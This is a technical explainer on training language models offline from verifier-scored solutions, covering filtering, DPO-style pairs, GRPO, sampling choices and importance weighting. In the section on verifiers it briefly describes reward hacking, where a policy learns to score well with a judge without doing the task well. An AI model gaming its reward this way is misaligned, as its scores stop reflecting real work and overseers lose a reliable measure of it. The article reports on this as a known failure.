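# Offline learning from verifier-scored model outputs: filtering and preference optimisation

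## Two ways to learn from checked solutions

Language models get better at mathematics, programming and similar work partly by training on their own attempts. A model writes several solutions to each of many problems, a program marks each solution correct or incorrect, and the marked solutions become training data. In the offline version, training starts after sampling has finished and uses a stored pool of problems, solutions and marks.

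Researchers use a pool of checked solutions in two main ways. Filtering, or rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), keeps the solutions that passed and trains the model to imitate them. Preference optimisation also uses the failures, pairing correct solutions with incorrect ones and training the model to favour the correct one in each pair. Some methods don't use pairs and instead give each solution, right or wrong, its own weight.

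### Probabilities and fine-tuning

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the problem and everything written so far. The probability of a whole solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a problem $x$ and a solution $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T$:

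$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The symbol π stands for the policy, a reinforcement learning term that here means the model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over solutions. A solution's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the solution gets longer. A solution of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a probability below 0.7%. Most formulas therefore use the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

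Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. In its simplest form, each step adjusts the model's parameters to increase $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ for a solution in the set. The probabilities of all possible solutions add up to one, so making this solution more likely reduces the total probability of the others. The training data do not determine which ones become less likely. Because all solutions depend on the same parameters, one that shares its opening steps with the imitated solution may well become more likely too.

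A training step can also make a solution less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) writes supervised fine-tuning, filtering, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning as versions of a single update, in which a coefficient multiplies the gradient of each solution's log-probability. A positive coefficient makes the solution more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves it out of the update. Filtering assigns 1 to every correct solution and 0 to every incorrect one. Methods that use incorrect solutions assign them a negative coefficient, and much of the research on these methods concerns how large that coefficient should be and what else it changes.

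### What the verifier checks

A verifier is the program or model that scores a solution, usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, checking the solution's final answer against it is enough. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had their model put its answer in a specified format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the correct one.

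For computer programs, the verifier runs the code against unit tests, which check that a given input produces the expected output. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote 164 programming problems, with an average of 7.7 tests each, for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They ran the model's programs in a sealed environment to contain any damage.

When a task has neither an answer key nor a complete set of tests, a second model can judge the outputs. *WebCoder* (2026), a paper on training models to build web pages, uses a model to grade screenshots on fixed scales for layout, text and design. A risk of using a judge is reward hacking, in which the policy finds ways to score well without doing the task well. Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models for their reasoning tasks because this tended to happen in large training runs.

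Even a strict rule doesn't fully measure whether a solution is correct. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) gave a score of zero to any solution that reached a limit of 4,352 tokens, so some of the solutions marked incorrect were just unfinished. Answer matching also passes solutions that reach the right number through bad reasoning.

### One problem, four solutions

Suppose a problem has only four possible solutions, and the verifier looks at nothing except the final answer.

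| Solution | Description | Probability | Verifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct and sound | 0.20 | 1 |
| B | correct answer through a flawed step | 0.10 | 1 |
| C | common wrong solution | 0.60 | 0 |
| D | rare wrong solution | 0.10 | 0 |

Ten samples from this policy would on average contain two copies of A, one of B, six of C and one of D. Filtering discards the seven failures and fine-tunes on the other three samples. If training ran until the model matched the distribution of the kept samples exactly, A would have a probability of two thirds and B one third. The probabilities of C and D would fall to zero only because those of A and B rise, since no training step uses C or D.

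Preference optimisation pairs each correct sample with each incorrect one. The same ten samples, three correct and seven incorrect, give 21 pairs, and C is the incorrect solution in 18 of them. Training on a pair such as A over C widens the gap between them by pushing A's probability up and C's down, both measured relative to a frozen copy of the model. C, the model's most common mistake, now gets most of the downward pressure. But the gap can also widen when both solutions lose probability, as long as C loses more.

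Neither method can tell A from B, because the verifier gave both a 1.

### Measuring the result

A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its sampled solutions that the verifier accepts, which here is 0.30. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. For this problem it is $1 - 0.7^k$, which gives 0.30 for one sample, 0.76 for four and 0.97 for ten.

In practice nobody knows the true pass rate, and putting an observed one into that formula gives a figure that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues therefore drew $n$ samples per problem (200 in their experiments), counted the $c$ correct ones, and computed the chance that $k$ of the $n$, picked at random, would include a correct one:

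$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

They then averaged this over all problems.

Greedy accuracy is the share of problems a model solves without sampling. The model takes the most probable token at every position, which yields one fixed solution per problem. In the example, the greedy choice would most likely be C, so the problem would count as a failure, while pass@10 would count it as nearly solved.

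The measures differ just as widely on real models. Before training, the base model in Chaudhry's experiment had a greedy accuracy of 67.3% on a set of counting problems. Its random samples were right 42.5% of the time, and within 64 attempts it solved 98% of the 100 problems on which Chaudhry measured pass@k. A training method can improve one of these figures and leave another unchanged, so a claim that one method beats another means little unless the measure is stated.

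### Fixed pools and fresh samples

Offline training uses a fixed pool of solutions, while online training samples new ones as the policy changes. Solutions are on-policy if they come from the current policy, and off-policy if they come from an older or different one. A pool that a model sampled from itself is on-policy only for the first update and becomes more off-policy with each later update. A pool from another model is off-policy from the start. Online training can also be off-policy if the copy of the model that generates solutions lags behind the copy being trained.

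Offline methods are usually compared with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an online method that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each problem, the policy generates a group of solutions and the verifier scores them. GRPO calculates each solution's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the solution's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. With the ten samples above, the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation 0.46, so each correct solution gets about +1.53 and each incorrect one about −0.65. The update makes solutions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and later groups come from the updated policy. A clipping rule stops rewarding changes to a token's probability beyond a set range around its value at sampling time. A penalty with coefficient β limits longer-term drift by growing with the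 policy's KL divergence from a frozen reference model, a measure of how far apart their probability distributions are. Some recipes, including Chaudhry's, set β to zero. When all the solutions in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group's scores don't change the policy.

### From rationales to verifiable rewards

Filtering is the oldest of these methods for language models that write out their reasoning. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model produce rationales, kept those that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the cycle.

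Preference optimisation was originally developed to train models on human judgements about which of two answers is better. The standard approach at the time was to fit a reward model to those judgements, then run reinforcement learning, sampling from the policy throughout. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) replaced both stages with a single loss, DPO, that trains directly on stored pairs of answers. The judgements don't have to come from humans, so DPO can also learn from correct and incorrect solutions if a verifier labels the pairs.

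Reinforcement learning then also adopted automatic checks. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a verification function replaces the reward model. Its own stage of this training used only roughly 10,000 prompts, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts it among the precursors of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

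In their work on R1, Guo and colleagues applied GRPO to a base model without prior supervised fine-tuning, and rewarded it only for correct final answers and for following a required format. Its average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Training for the finished R1 also included filtering, in a round of rejection sampling and supervised fine-tuning between its reinforcement learning stages.

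By 2026 some developers used this kind of training routinely, and others ran it at very large scale. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose training ends with a GRPO variant on problems whose solutions a program can check. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection describes sampling over 100 million attempts on 10,500 GPUs in four weeks.

### Why anyone still trains on a fixed pool

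Another reason for the continued interest in offline methods is the time that online training spends on sampling. A model writes its solutions one token at a time, and in a synchronous system the update has to wait for the longest one. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, collected earlier measurements in which sampling took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of training-step time. Their own measurements, on shorter outputs, were 49% and 58%. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that a single round of sampling typically takes 15 to 20 minutes for a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters.

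An offline pool requires that work only once. Chaudhry drew 192 solutions per problem from the base model and reused them in all single-round filtering runs. The saving matters more for agents, models that act through tools over many steps, because each attempt may involve long searches or waits. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes a research agent whose developers chose DPO on about 21,000 stored pairs to avoid the expense of online training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) reports that agents that operate graphical interfaces are also often trained on pairs of successful and failed attempts from static datasets.

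Developers often already have solutions from earlier runs and from stronger models, so a smaller model can train on work it could rarely have produced itself. Guo and colleagues, for example, trained several smaller models on reasoning generated by R1.

Online training also differs less from offline training than the names suggest, because large systems overlap sampling with training and so learn from slightly stale solutions. In one of the two set-ups that *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes, the solutions are up to one policy version old. In experiments by Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), reported in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, they were more than 400 gradient steps old.

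### The use of a failure

Filtering discards wrong solutions, though each takes about as much compute to sample as a correct one of the same length. On Chaudhry's mixed set of easy, medium and hard problems, filtering used 7,961 of 19,200 sampled solutions. If none of the samples for a problem are correct, filtering leaves nothing to train on for that problem. Zelikman and colleagues ran into this limit in 2022, when their training cycle stopped improving the model once it solved no new problems.

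The discarded solutions may not contain anything useful. In the four-solution example, imitating A and B for long enough removes C and D entirely, so penalising C directly could do no better on that problem. The case for using failures has to rest on what the example leaves out: real training stops early, correct samples may be scarce, and the model has to do well on problems that were never in the pool. One argument against using failures is that a wrong solution usually contains many sound steps, and penalising the whole solution penalises those steps too. So when can a model learn something from failed solutions that it cannot learn from successful ones?

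## Sampling and scoring the solutions

What a model can learn from failures depends first on which failed and correct solutions are in the pool. Building the pool requires choosing the problems, the model that writes the solutions, the sampling settings and a rule for which solutions to keep. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the literature documents these choices poorly and that many are made by trial and error.

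### Choosing the problems

Reusing the problems from a model's earlier fine-tuning is simplest, according to the same textbook, but can cause some overfitting.

A fixed budget can go towards more problems or more solutions to each. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on seven datasets of 36,000 to 2.2 million samples, then modelled its accuracy as a function of the number of problems and the number of solutions per problem. On a common scale, the coefficients were 4.8 and 2.6 respectively. The ratio is rough because three constants were fitted to only seven datasets. Nearly doubling the number of solutions for a similar set of problems still raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME mathematics examination from 41.3% to 49.3%. For software engineering tasks, *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) reports similar gains from adding problems and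 from adding solutions per problem.

### Choosing the model that writes the solutions

When the model in training (the student) generates its own solutions, it trains on text it was already likely to produce. A stronger model solves more of the hard problems in the same number of attempts, but each attempt takes more compute, and its solutions may be harder for the student to imitate.

With the same amount of compute, a weaker model can have a better chance than a stronger one of producing a correct solution. Generating a token takes compute roughly proportional to a model's size, so one sample from a model with 27 billion parameters takes about as much as three from a model with 9 billion. If the smaller model has a pass rate of 0.2 on some problem, three attempts give it a 49% chance of at least one correct solution. The larger model would need a pass rate of 0.49 to match that in its single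 attempt.

*Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compared a smaller and a larger Gemma2 model on MATH, a set of competition problems. With three samples per problem from the smaller model and one from the larger, the smaller model's coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct solution) was 11% higher. With thirty samples against ten, the lead shrank to 6%. The smaller model also produced far more distinct correct solutions per problem. All three fine-tuned models did better when trained on the smaller model's solutions than on the larger model's, including the larger, 27-billion-parameter model itself, even though more of the smaller model's accepted solutions contained faulty reasoning.

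Training on a stronger model's solutions can make a student worse if the student finds them hard to fit. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on solutions to programming problems by the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. Its score on OJBench, a set of programming contest problems, fell from 18.75% to 8.73%. Training on its own solutions, with the teacher picking the best of five, left the score almost unchanged at 18.32%. Huang and colleagues blamed the teacher's style. To test this, they had the two models alternate within each solution, with the student writing the connecting phrases and the teacher writing the technical content. The score rose to 25.43%, which is good evidence for their explanation because the technical content still came from the same teacher.

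*Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) also reports that a student model got worse after training on solutions from GPT-OSS-120B. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) compares teacher-written and student-written solutions token by token. Tokens that contradict a confident prediction by the student appear often in the teacher's solutions, even when both models belong to the same family, but seldom in the student's own.

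This damage does not always occur. Liu and colleagues got their gains from solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, but their student was a base model without an established reasoning style. Huang and colleagues consider another model's style generally harmless to such a student.

A third option is to sample solutions from a version of the student that has already been trained with reinforcement learning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared such a model with the larger Qwen3-14B. Each model made up to 128 attempts per problem, and one correct solution to each solved problem went into its training set. Qwen3-14B solved 15,607 problems and the reinforcement-trained model 14,512. Training the original student on either set raised its mathematics scores by similar amounts, but on twelve tests outside mathematics the reinforcement-trained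 model's solutions worked better. A mixture with 30% from Qwen3-14B worked better still. Answer format may explain part of the difference between the two sets, because after training on Qwen3-14B's solutions alone, the student scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would get about 10%.

Sampling solutions from a reinforcement-trained model saves money only if the reinforcement learning has already happened. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) includes this sampling in its pipeline. It draws four solutions per query from its reinforcement-trained model, then retrains a clean earlier checkpoint on about a million filtered examples.

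Some methods still use solutions from a teacher or expert but make them easier for the student to learn from. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes sampling the student repeatedly to find where it goes wrong, then choosing the correct teacher solution whose next steps the student can most easily reproduce. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) turns expert solutions into reasoning in the student's own style. A model that can see the expert's solution while writing tends to refer to it and to make fewer self-corrections, so the method has the student write the reasoning and adds guidance only where necessary.

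### Temperature and number of samples

The sampling temperature T controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. Each token's probability is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. If the four solutions in the running example differed at a single token, T = 0.5 would raise the probability of the common wrong solution C from 0.60 to 0.86 and lower the pass rate from 0.30 to 0.12. At T = 2, the pass rate would be 0.41.

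But a high temperature also adds mistakes at many positions in a long solution. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored 48.4% on the 2025 AIME at a temperature of 0.6 and 45.4% at 1.0. Settings vary widely in practice. *Self-Explore* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) drew 100 solutions per problem at 0.7, while Chaudhry drew 192 at 1.0.

The pass rate p and the number of samples n determine what a problem contributes to the pool. Filtering needs at least one correct solution, and the chance of that is pass@k with k = n:

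$$P(\text{at least one correct}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

A pair needs a correct solution and an incorrect one:

$$P(\text{both kinds}) = 1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

The expected number of correct solutions is $np$. If every correct solution is paired with every incorrect one, the expected number of pairs is $n(n-1)p(1-p)$. Eight samples per problem give these results:

| Pass rate | Chance of at least one correct | Chance of both kinds | Expected correct solutions | Expected pairs |
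|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.50 | 0.996 | 0.99 | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| 0.95 | about 1 | 0.34 | 7.6 | 2.7 |

In a pool with equal numbers of these three types of problem, filtering without a cap would take 63% of its training solutions from the easy problems and 3% from the hard ones. In contrast, 72% of pairs would come from problems with a pass rate of 0.5. Easy problems would yield as few pairs as hard ones because they rarely produce a failure.

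Real pools have the same bias. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined part of MetaMathQA, a widely used set of sampled solutions, and found that this part had no new solutions for 51.1% of the hardest MATH training problems. In Chaudhry's mixed pool, about a third of the problems were hard, but only 595 of the 7,961 correct solutions were for those problems.

Stricter rules for choosing pairs concentrate them further on problems with intermediate pass rates. Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, used a problem only if two or three of five samples were correct. A problem with a pass rate of 0.5 meets that condition 62.5% of the time, and one with a pass rate of 0.05 or 0.95 meets it only about 2% of the time. Between 17% and 30% of their problems met the condition, depending on how they generated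 the solutions.

Developers can avoid the need for mixed results from a single model by taking the two responses in a preference pair from different models. *Olmo 3* (2025) pairs responses from a stronger and a weaker model.

### Balancing easy and hard problems

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of solutions kept per problem. In the example above, a cap of one raises the hard problems' share from 3% to 14%. Without a cap, a strong bias can arise even when a reward model gives graded scores. In the textbook's example of five prompts with four solutions each, the five highest-scoring solutions overall include two for one prompt and none for another.

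But a tight cap throws away variety. When Hou and colleagues trained students on every correct solution a reinforcement learning run had found, about 39,000 in all, instead of one per problem, performance outside mathematics improved greatly. Using a model to label the method in each solution, they also found that larger pools covered more of the rare methods, and that students trained on those pools used the rare methods more often. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), however, concludes that the structure and quality of reasoning data matter more than its scale. Chaudhry suggests that a cap might have helped filtering in the experiment described earlier, but did not test one.

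A cap does not add correct solutions for problems where sampling found too few. Getting at least one correct solution with 95% probability takes 59 samples at a pass rate of 0.05 and 299 at 0.01. Tong and colleagues therefore kept sampling until each problem had 40 correct solutions, which takes about 42 attempts on average at a pass rate of 0.95 and 800 at 0.05. A second version made the target proportional to difficulty, with up to 192 correct solutions for the hardest problems and at least one for every problem.

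They compared the resulting datasets with one of the same size, about 590,000 examples, built by sampling every problem equally. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks changed as follows:

| Model trained | Equal sampling | 40 correct per problem | More for harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
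| Llama3-70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

The gains were small for the two stronger models. Tong and colleagues suspect that these models had already learned most of what they could from the problems, in which case new problems would help more than new solutions. They also found that adding a single solution for each hard problem to the equally sampled set made little difference to MATH results, so hard problems seem to need several solutions each.

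The full procedure took roughly 150 million samples and 160 GPU-days, most of which were used on the last few problems. With a limit of 2,048 attempts per problem, about 5 million samples were enough to produce 40 correct solutions each for over 90% of the problems.

Other schemes use less compute by allocating samples more selectively. In *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026), every problem gets 2 attempts, those still unsolved get 10 more, and the remainder get 100. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), a method for online training, makes the number of samples proportional to $1/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the problem. A problem with a success rate of 0.05 then gets 4.4 times as many samples as one at 0.95, whereas getting the same number of correct solutions from each would require 19 times as many. The estimate of $p$ starts with a few assumed results, so that a run of failures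 doesn't reduce it to zero and permanently exclude the problem.

Some problems are worth excluding. After k samples, one more raises the chance of having a correct solution by $(1-p)^k p$, where p is the problem's pass rate. For k = 8, the increase is 0.033 at a pass rate of 0.05, but only 0.002 at 0.5 and 0.001 at 0.001. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) uses this reasoning to give fewer attempts to easy problems and to those that are probably unsolvable, although it does so when a model is answering questions rather than building a pool.

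Selection by difficulty goes further and drops such problems entirely. In *LongZero* (2026), a model answers its own generated questions in small batches and keeps a question as soon as it has one right and one wrong answer. Two models kept 13.1% and 17.7% of their questions. Many of the questions the models always failed were defective, for example because two documents gave conflicting values. Hou and colleagues also found that excluding problems never solved during reinforcement learning improved results outside mathematics, though it shrank the training set to about 10,000 examples.

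The benefit is less certain for filtering. Chaudhry restricted one training set of 100 problems to the 73 on which the base model got between one and seven of eight samples right. Accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower than with all 100, a difference close to the variation between machines. The remaining problems were still unevenly represented because each contributed solutions in proportion to its pass rate. Training on problems of mixed difficulty gave accuracy 3.7 points higher than training on easy problems alone.

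### Removing duplicates

Removing exact duplicates also changes the balance between solutions to the same problem. In the running example, C was the incorrect solution in 18 of the 21 pairs. With one copy of each solution, C is in only two of the four pairs, so the pool no longer shows that C is the model's most common mistake.

Long solutions rarely match word for word, even when they follow the same method, so exact matching removes few duplicates. Hwang and colleagues removed duplicates with heuristics. They used each solution in at most one pair, matching correct solutions with the incorrect ones whose text differed most. In the running example, that would leave only two pairs.

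Variety can also come from the sampling method. Dokmeci and colleagues asked a model for five different approaches to a problem and then for a solution using each. After DPO training, the best accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, was 81.2%, compared with 77.6% with ordinary temperature sampling. On MATH the two were almost level, at 52.4% and 52.2%.

Public datasets need checking as well. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) describes a DPO dataset that shrank from 3,000 entries to 1,659 after repeated problems and pairs with matching final answers were removed. Some pairs contained the same text twice, which provides no training signal for DPO because the model always assigns both responses the same probability.

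### Cut-off outputs and missing stop signals

Every sampling run has a maximum output length, and a solution that reaches it usually has no final answer. Chaudhry used a trial run to set the limit at 4,352 tokens. The 99th percentile length of correct solutions was 3,478 tokens for the problem type with the longest correct solutions, and Chaudhry added 25% and rounded up.

If the length limit is too low, filtering discards the cut-off solutions, which biases the pool towards short ones. In pair training, cut-off solutions can end up as the incorrect half of a pair, so the model learns to avoid reasoning that may have been sound but unfinished. Leaving them out of the pairs avoids this.

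Liu and colleagues compared leaving out samples that exceeded the token limit with penalising them in online training. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, about 30% of early samples ran over, and leaving them out worked clearly better. The advantage shrank at 16,000 tokens and had almost disappeared at 24,000. At 32,000, penalising them was better, scoring 71.4% against 70.2% on the 2024 AIME. None of these studies includes a comparable test for offline pairs, but the likely reason applies there too. When the limit is generous, an output that still hasn't finished is more likely to have stopped making progress.

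Some outputs reach the length limit because the model never learned to stop. A language model ends its output by producing a special end token, and fine-tuning doesn't teach it to do this if the training examples lack that token or the loss ignores it. Chaudhry's first filtering runs had this fault, and 36% of outputs on the validation problems reached the limit. Chaudhry restarted the runs with the end token included. The final filtered models reached the limit on 1.7% to 3.3% of test problems, compared with 4.3% for the base model.

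Many outputs reach the maximum length when the token limit is too low or when the model hasn't been trained to produce its end token. If the limit is too low, the text breaks off before an answer, mostly on hard problems, and raising the limit helps. Liu and colleagues' model gained 1.6 points on the 2024 AIME when they doubled its limit to 64,000 tokens. A model that can't stop may solve an easy problem in a few lines and then keep writing, so its truncation rate is high even on easy problems, and a larger limit only makes its outputs longer.

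## Training only on solutions that pass

Filtering uses the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Its full name is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, after a method in statistics. Manning's textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling* explains that when statisticians can't sample from a complicated distribution, they sample from a simpler one and discard the draws that fail a check. Here the simpler distribution is the model's own output, and the verifier checks each draw.

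### The loss and its gradient

Let μ be the distribution of the model that sampled the pool, and let $r(x,y)$ be the verifier's score, 1 or 0. The filtering loss is

$$L(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\mu}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\log \pi(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

Incorrect solutions drop out of this average.

Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward $J(\pi)$, which with scores of 0 and 1 is the policy's pass rate. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, its gradient, known as the policy gradient, is

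$$\nabla J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log \pi(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

The only difference is the distribution the samples come from. If they come from the current policy, μ equals π, and a filtering step is a policy gradient step in which failures have zero weight. Zelikman and colleagues noted this connection for STaR, although STaR generated one greedy solution per problem and took many steps on the same batch.

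A failed solution loses probability even though it has zero weight in training. Suppose the model in the running example has one adjustable score per solution and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. The first training step then changes each score in proportion to $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-0.30)$, which is +0.14 for A, +0.07 for B, −0.18 for C and −0.03 for D, so the score of C, the common mistake, falls the most.

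Subtracting a baseline of 0.30 from every reward would give C and D negative weights but leave the average step unchanged, because $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero over the policy's own samples. With fresh samples, a baseline that penalises failures therefore makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average direction. It can change that direction only after the policy has moved away from the model that generated the pool.

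With a fixed pool, that happens from the second update onwards. Written as an average over the current policy, the filtering step becomes

$$-\nabla L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\mu(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

The ratio μ/π gives extra weight to accepted solutions that the policy now produces less often than the sampling model did. It can become extreme when the solutions come from a source other than the model being trained. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, analysed fine-tuning on a single reference solution per problem, where the ratio becomes 1/π and a solution with very low probability under the model can dominate the update. This may partly explain why some student models get worse when they train on a stronger model's solutions.

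### The distribution filtering aims for

For a single problem, the best possible policy maximises $\sum_y \mu(y)\,r(y)\log\pi(y)$ while its probabilities add up to one. At the maximum, $\mu(y)\,r(y)/\pi(y)$ has the same value for every accepted solution, which gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\mu(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)}{p(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the sampling model's pass rate on the problem. The target is the sampling model's own distribution restricted to correct solutions. In the example, this gives the two thirds for A and one third for B worked out earlier, so B's probability more than triples despite its flawed step. A was twice as likely as B before training and is still twice as likely afterwards.

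A real pool contains only a few samples from μ, so the model fits those texts. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, derive the same kind of target for any non-negative weights. They warn that with few samples, the policy can quickly concentrate on those samples. If a hard problem has just one accepted solution, the loss is lowest when the model produces that text every time.

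The loss has a minimum, which helps keep training stable. A log-probability is never above zero, so the loss can't be negative, and in the example it can't fall below 0.19. As the policy approaches the target, the average gradient shrinks to zero. Giving a solution a fixed negative weight would remove the lower bound on the loss, because the solution's log-probability can fall without limit. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, attribute the stability of filtering methods to the absence of negatively weighted terms.

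### A lower bound on the pass rate

Filtering also has a justification that doesn't require the pool to be on-policy. The policy's pass rate can be written as an average over the sampling model's solutions, provided that the sampling model could have produced every correct solution the policy produces:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,r(y)\right]$$

For any positive number $u$, $u \ge 1+\log u$. Applying this to the ratio π/μ gives

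$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[r(y)\log\pi(y)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[r(y)\,(1-\log\mu(y))\big]$$

The second term doesn't depend on π, and the first is the filtering loss with its sign reversed. Minimising the loss therefore raises a lower bound on the pass rate. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) applied this older result from reinforcement learning to fine-tuning language models.

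The bound is exact when π equals μ and becomes looser as π moves away from μ. In the example, the pass rate and the bound both start at 0.30. At the filtering target, the ratio is 3.33 for both A and B, so the bound is $0.3\,(1+\ln 3.33) = 0.66$, while the true pass rate is 1.

This makes filtering a form of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first restricts the current policy to correct solutions to form a target distribution, and the second fits the policy to that target. Sampling a new pool makes the bound exact again, so if each fit were perfect, the pass rate could never fall from one round to the next. ReST-EM, which repeats filtering in rounds, is named after expectation-maximisation.

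A loose bound does no harm in the four-solution example, because the policy that maximises it also has a pass rate of 1. The looseness matters when the same choice sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with two levers. The right lever always gives a reward of 1, and the left lever gives the same reward half the time. If the data contain equally many pulls of each lever, the successes include twice as many right pulls as left pulls. A policy trained on those successes learns to pull right two thirds of the time and gets an average reward of 5/6, though always pulling right would get 1.

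An approach to a problem can behave like the left lever, even when a single text can't because the verifier always gives it the same score. Suppose a model makes random slips after choosing a certain method, and fine-tuning doesn't remove them. Filtering will keep that method in proportion to how often it worked, even if another method is more reliable.

### Weighting the accepted solutions

Qin and Springenberg's remedy, importance-weighted fine-tuning, still trains only on successes but gives them unequal weights. It introduces a third distribution, $q$, and applies the same inequality to π/q:

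$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{q(y)}{\mu(y)}\,r(y)\log\pi(y)\right] + \text{constant}$$

Setting $q$ equal to μ gives ordinary filtering. The closer $q$ is to the current policy, the tighter the bound. In the lever example, if $q$ is updated to match the policy after each complete fit, the odds of pulling right go from 2:1 to 4:1 to 8:1, and the average reward rises from 0.83 to 0.90 to 0.94, using the same successful pulls each time. The weights recover some information about the discarded failures, because μ gives how often each lever was tried and the successes show how often it was rewarded.

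However, the policy ends up making only one choice. For long solutions, the ratio $q/\mu$ is also a product of hundreds or thousands of token ratios, so it can become enormous. Qin and Springenberg therefore use a delayed copy of the policy for $q$ and clip or smooth the weights. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) instead accepts a looser bound to avoid the numerical instability of such ratios.

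Qin and Springenberg tested their method by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 curated reasoning examples. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, their method raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 56.7% to 66.7%, or three more problems out of 30. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 60.6% to 64.1%, and MATH-500 barely changed. Qin and Springenberg had no access to the model that wrote the examples, so they used the student model before fine-tuning in place of μ, and the resulting weights only roughly approximated those in the derivation.

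Other groups have found smaller benefits from importance weighting. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained LLaMA-2-7B on medical examination questions. Importance weighting averaged 36.3%, compared with 33.4% for ordinary fine-tuning and 42.0% for their own method. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also reports a better final result for its own method than for importance weighting.

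Wu and colleagues instead tried to cancel the 1/π term. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently gives that token. To test it, they sampled four solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for each of 100,000 mathematics questions and kept about 140,000 correct ones for training. Ordinary fine-tuning on these solutions raised the average score on five benchmarks from 15.9% to 24.0%, and DFT raised it to 35.4%. GRPO, an online method that also learns from failures, reached 32.0%. At least for this model, weighting the successes differently was enough to close the gap between filtering and online training, so that gap can't be taken as a measure of how much the discarded failures would have helped.

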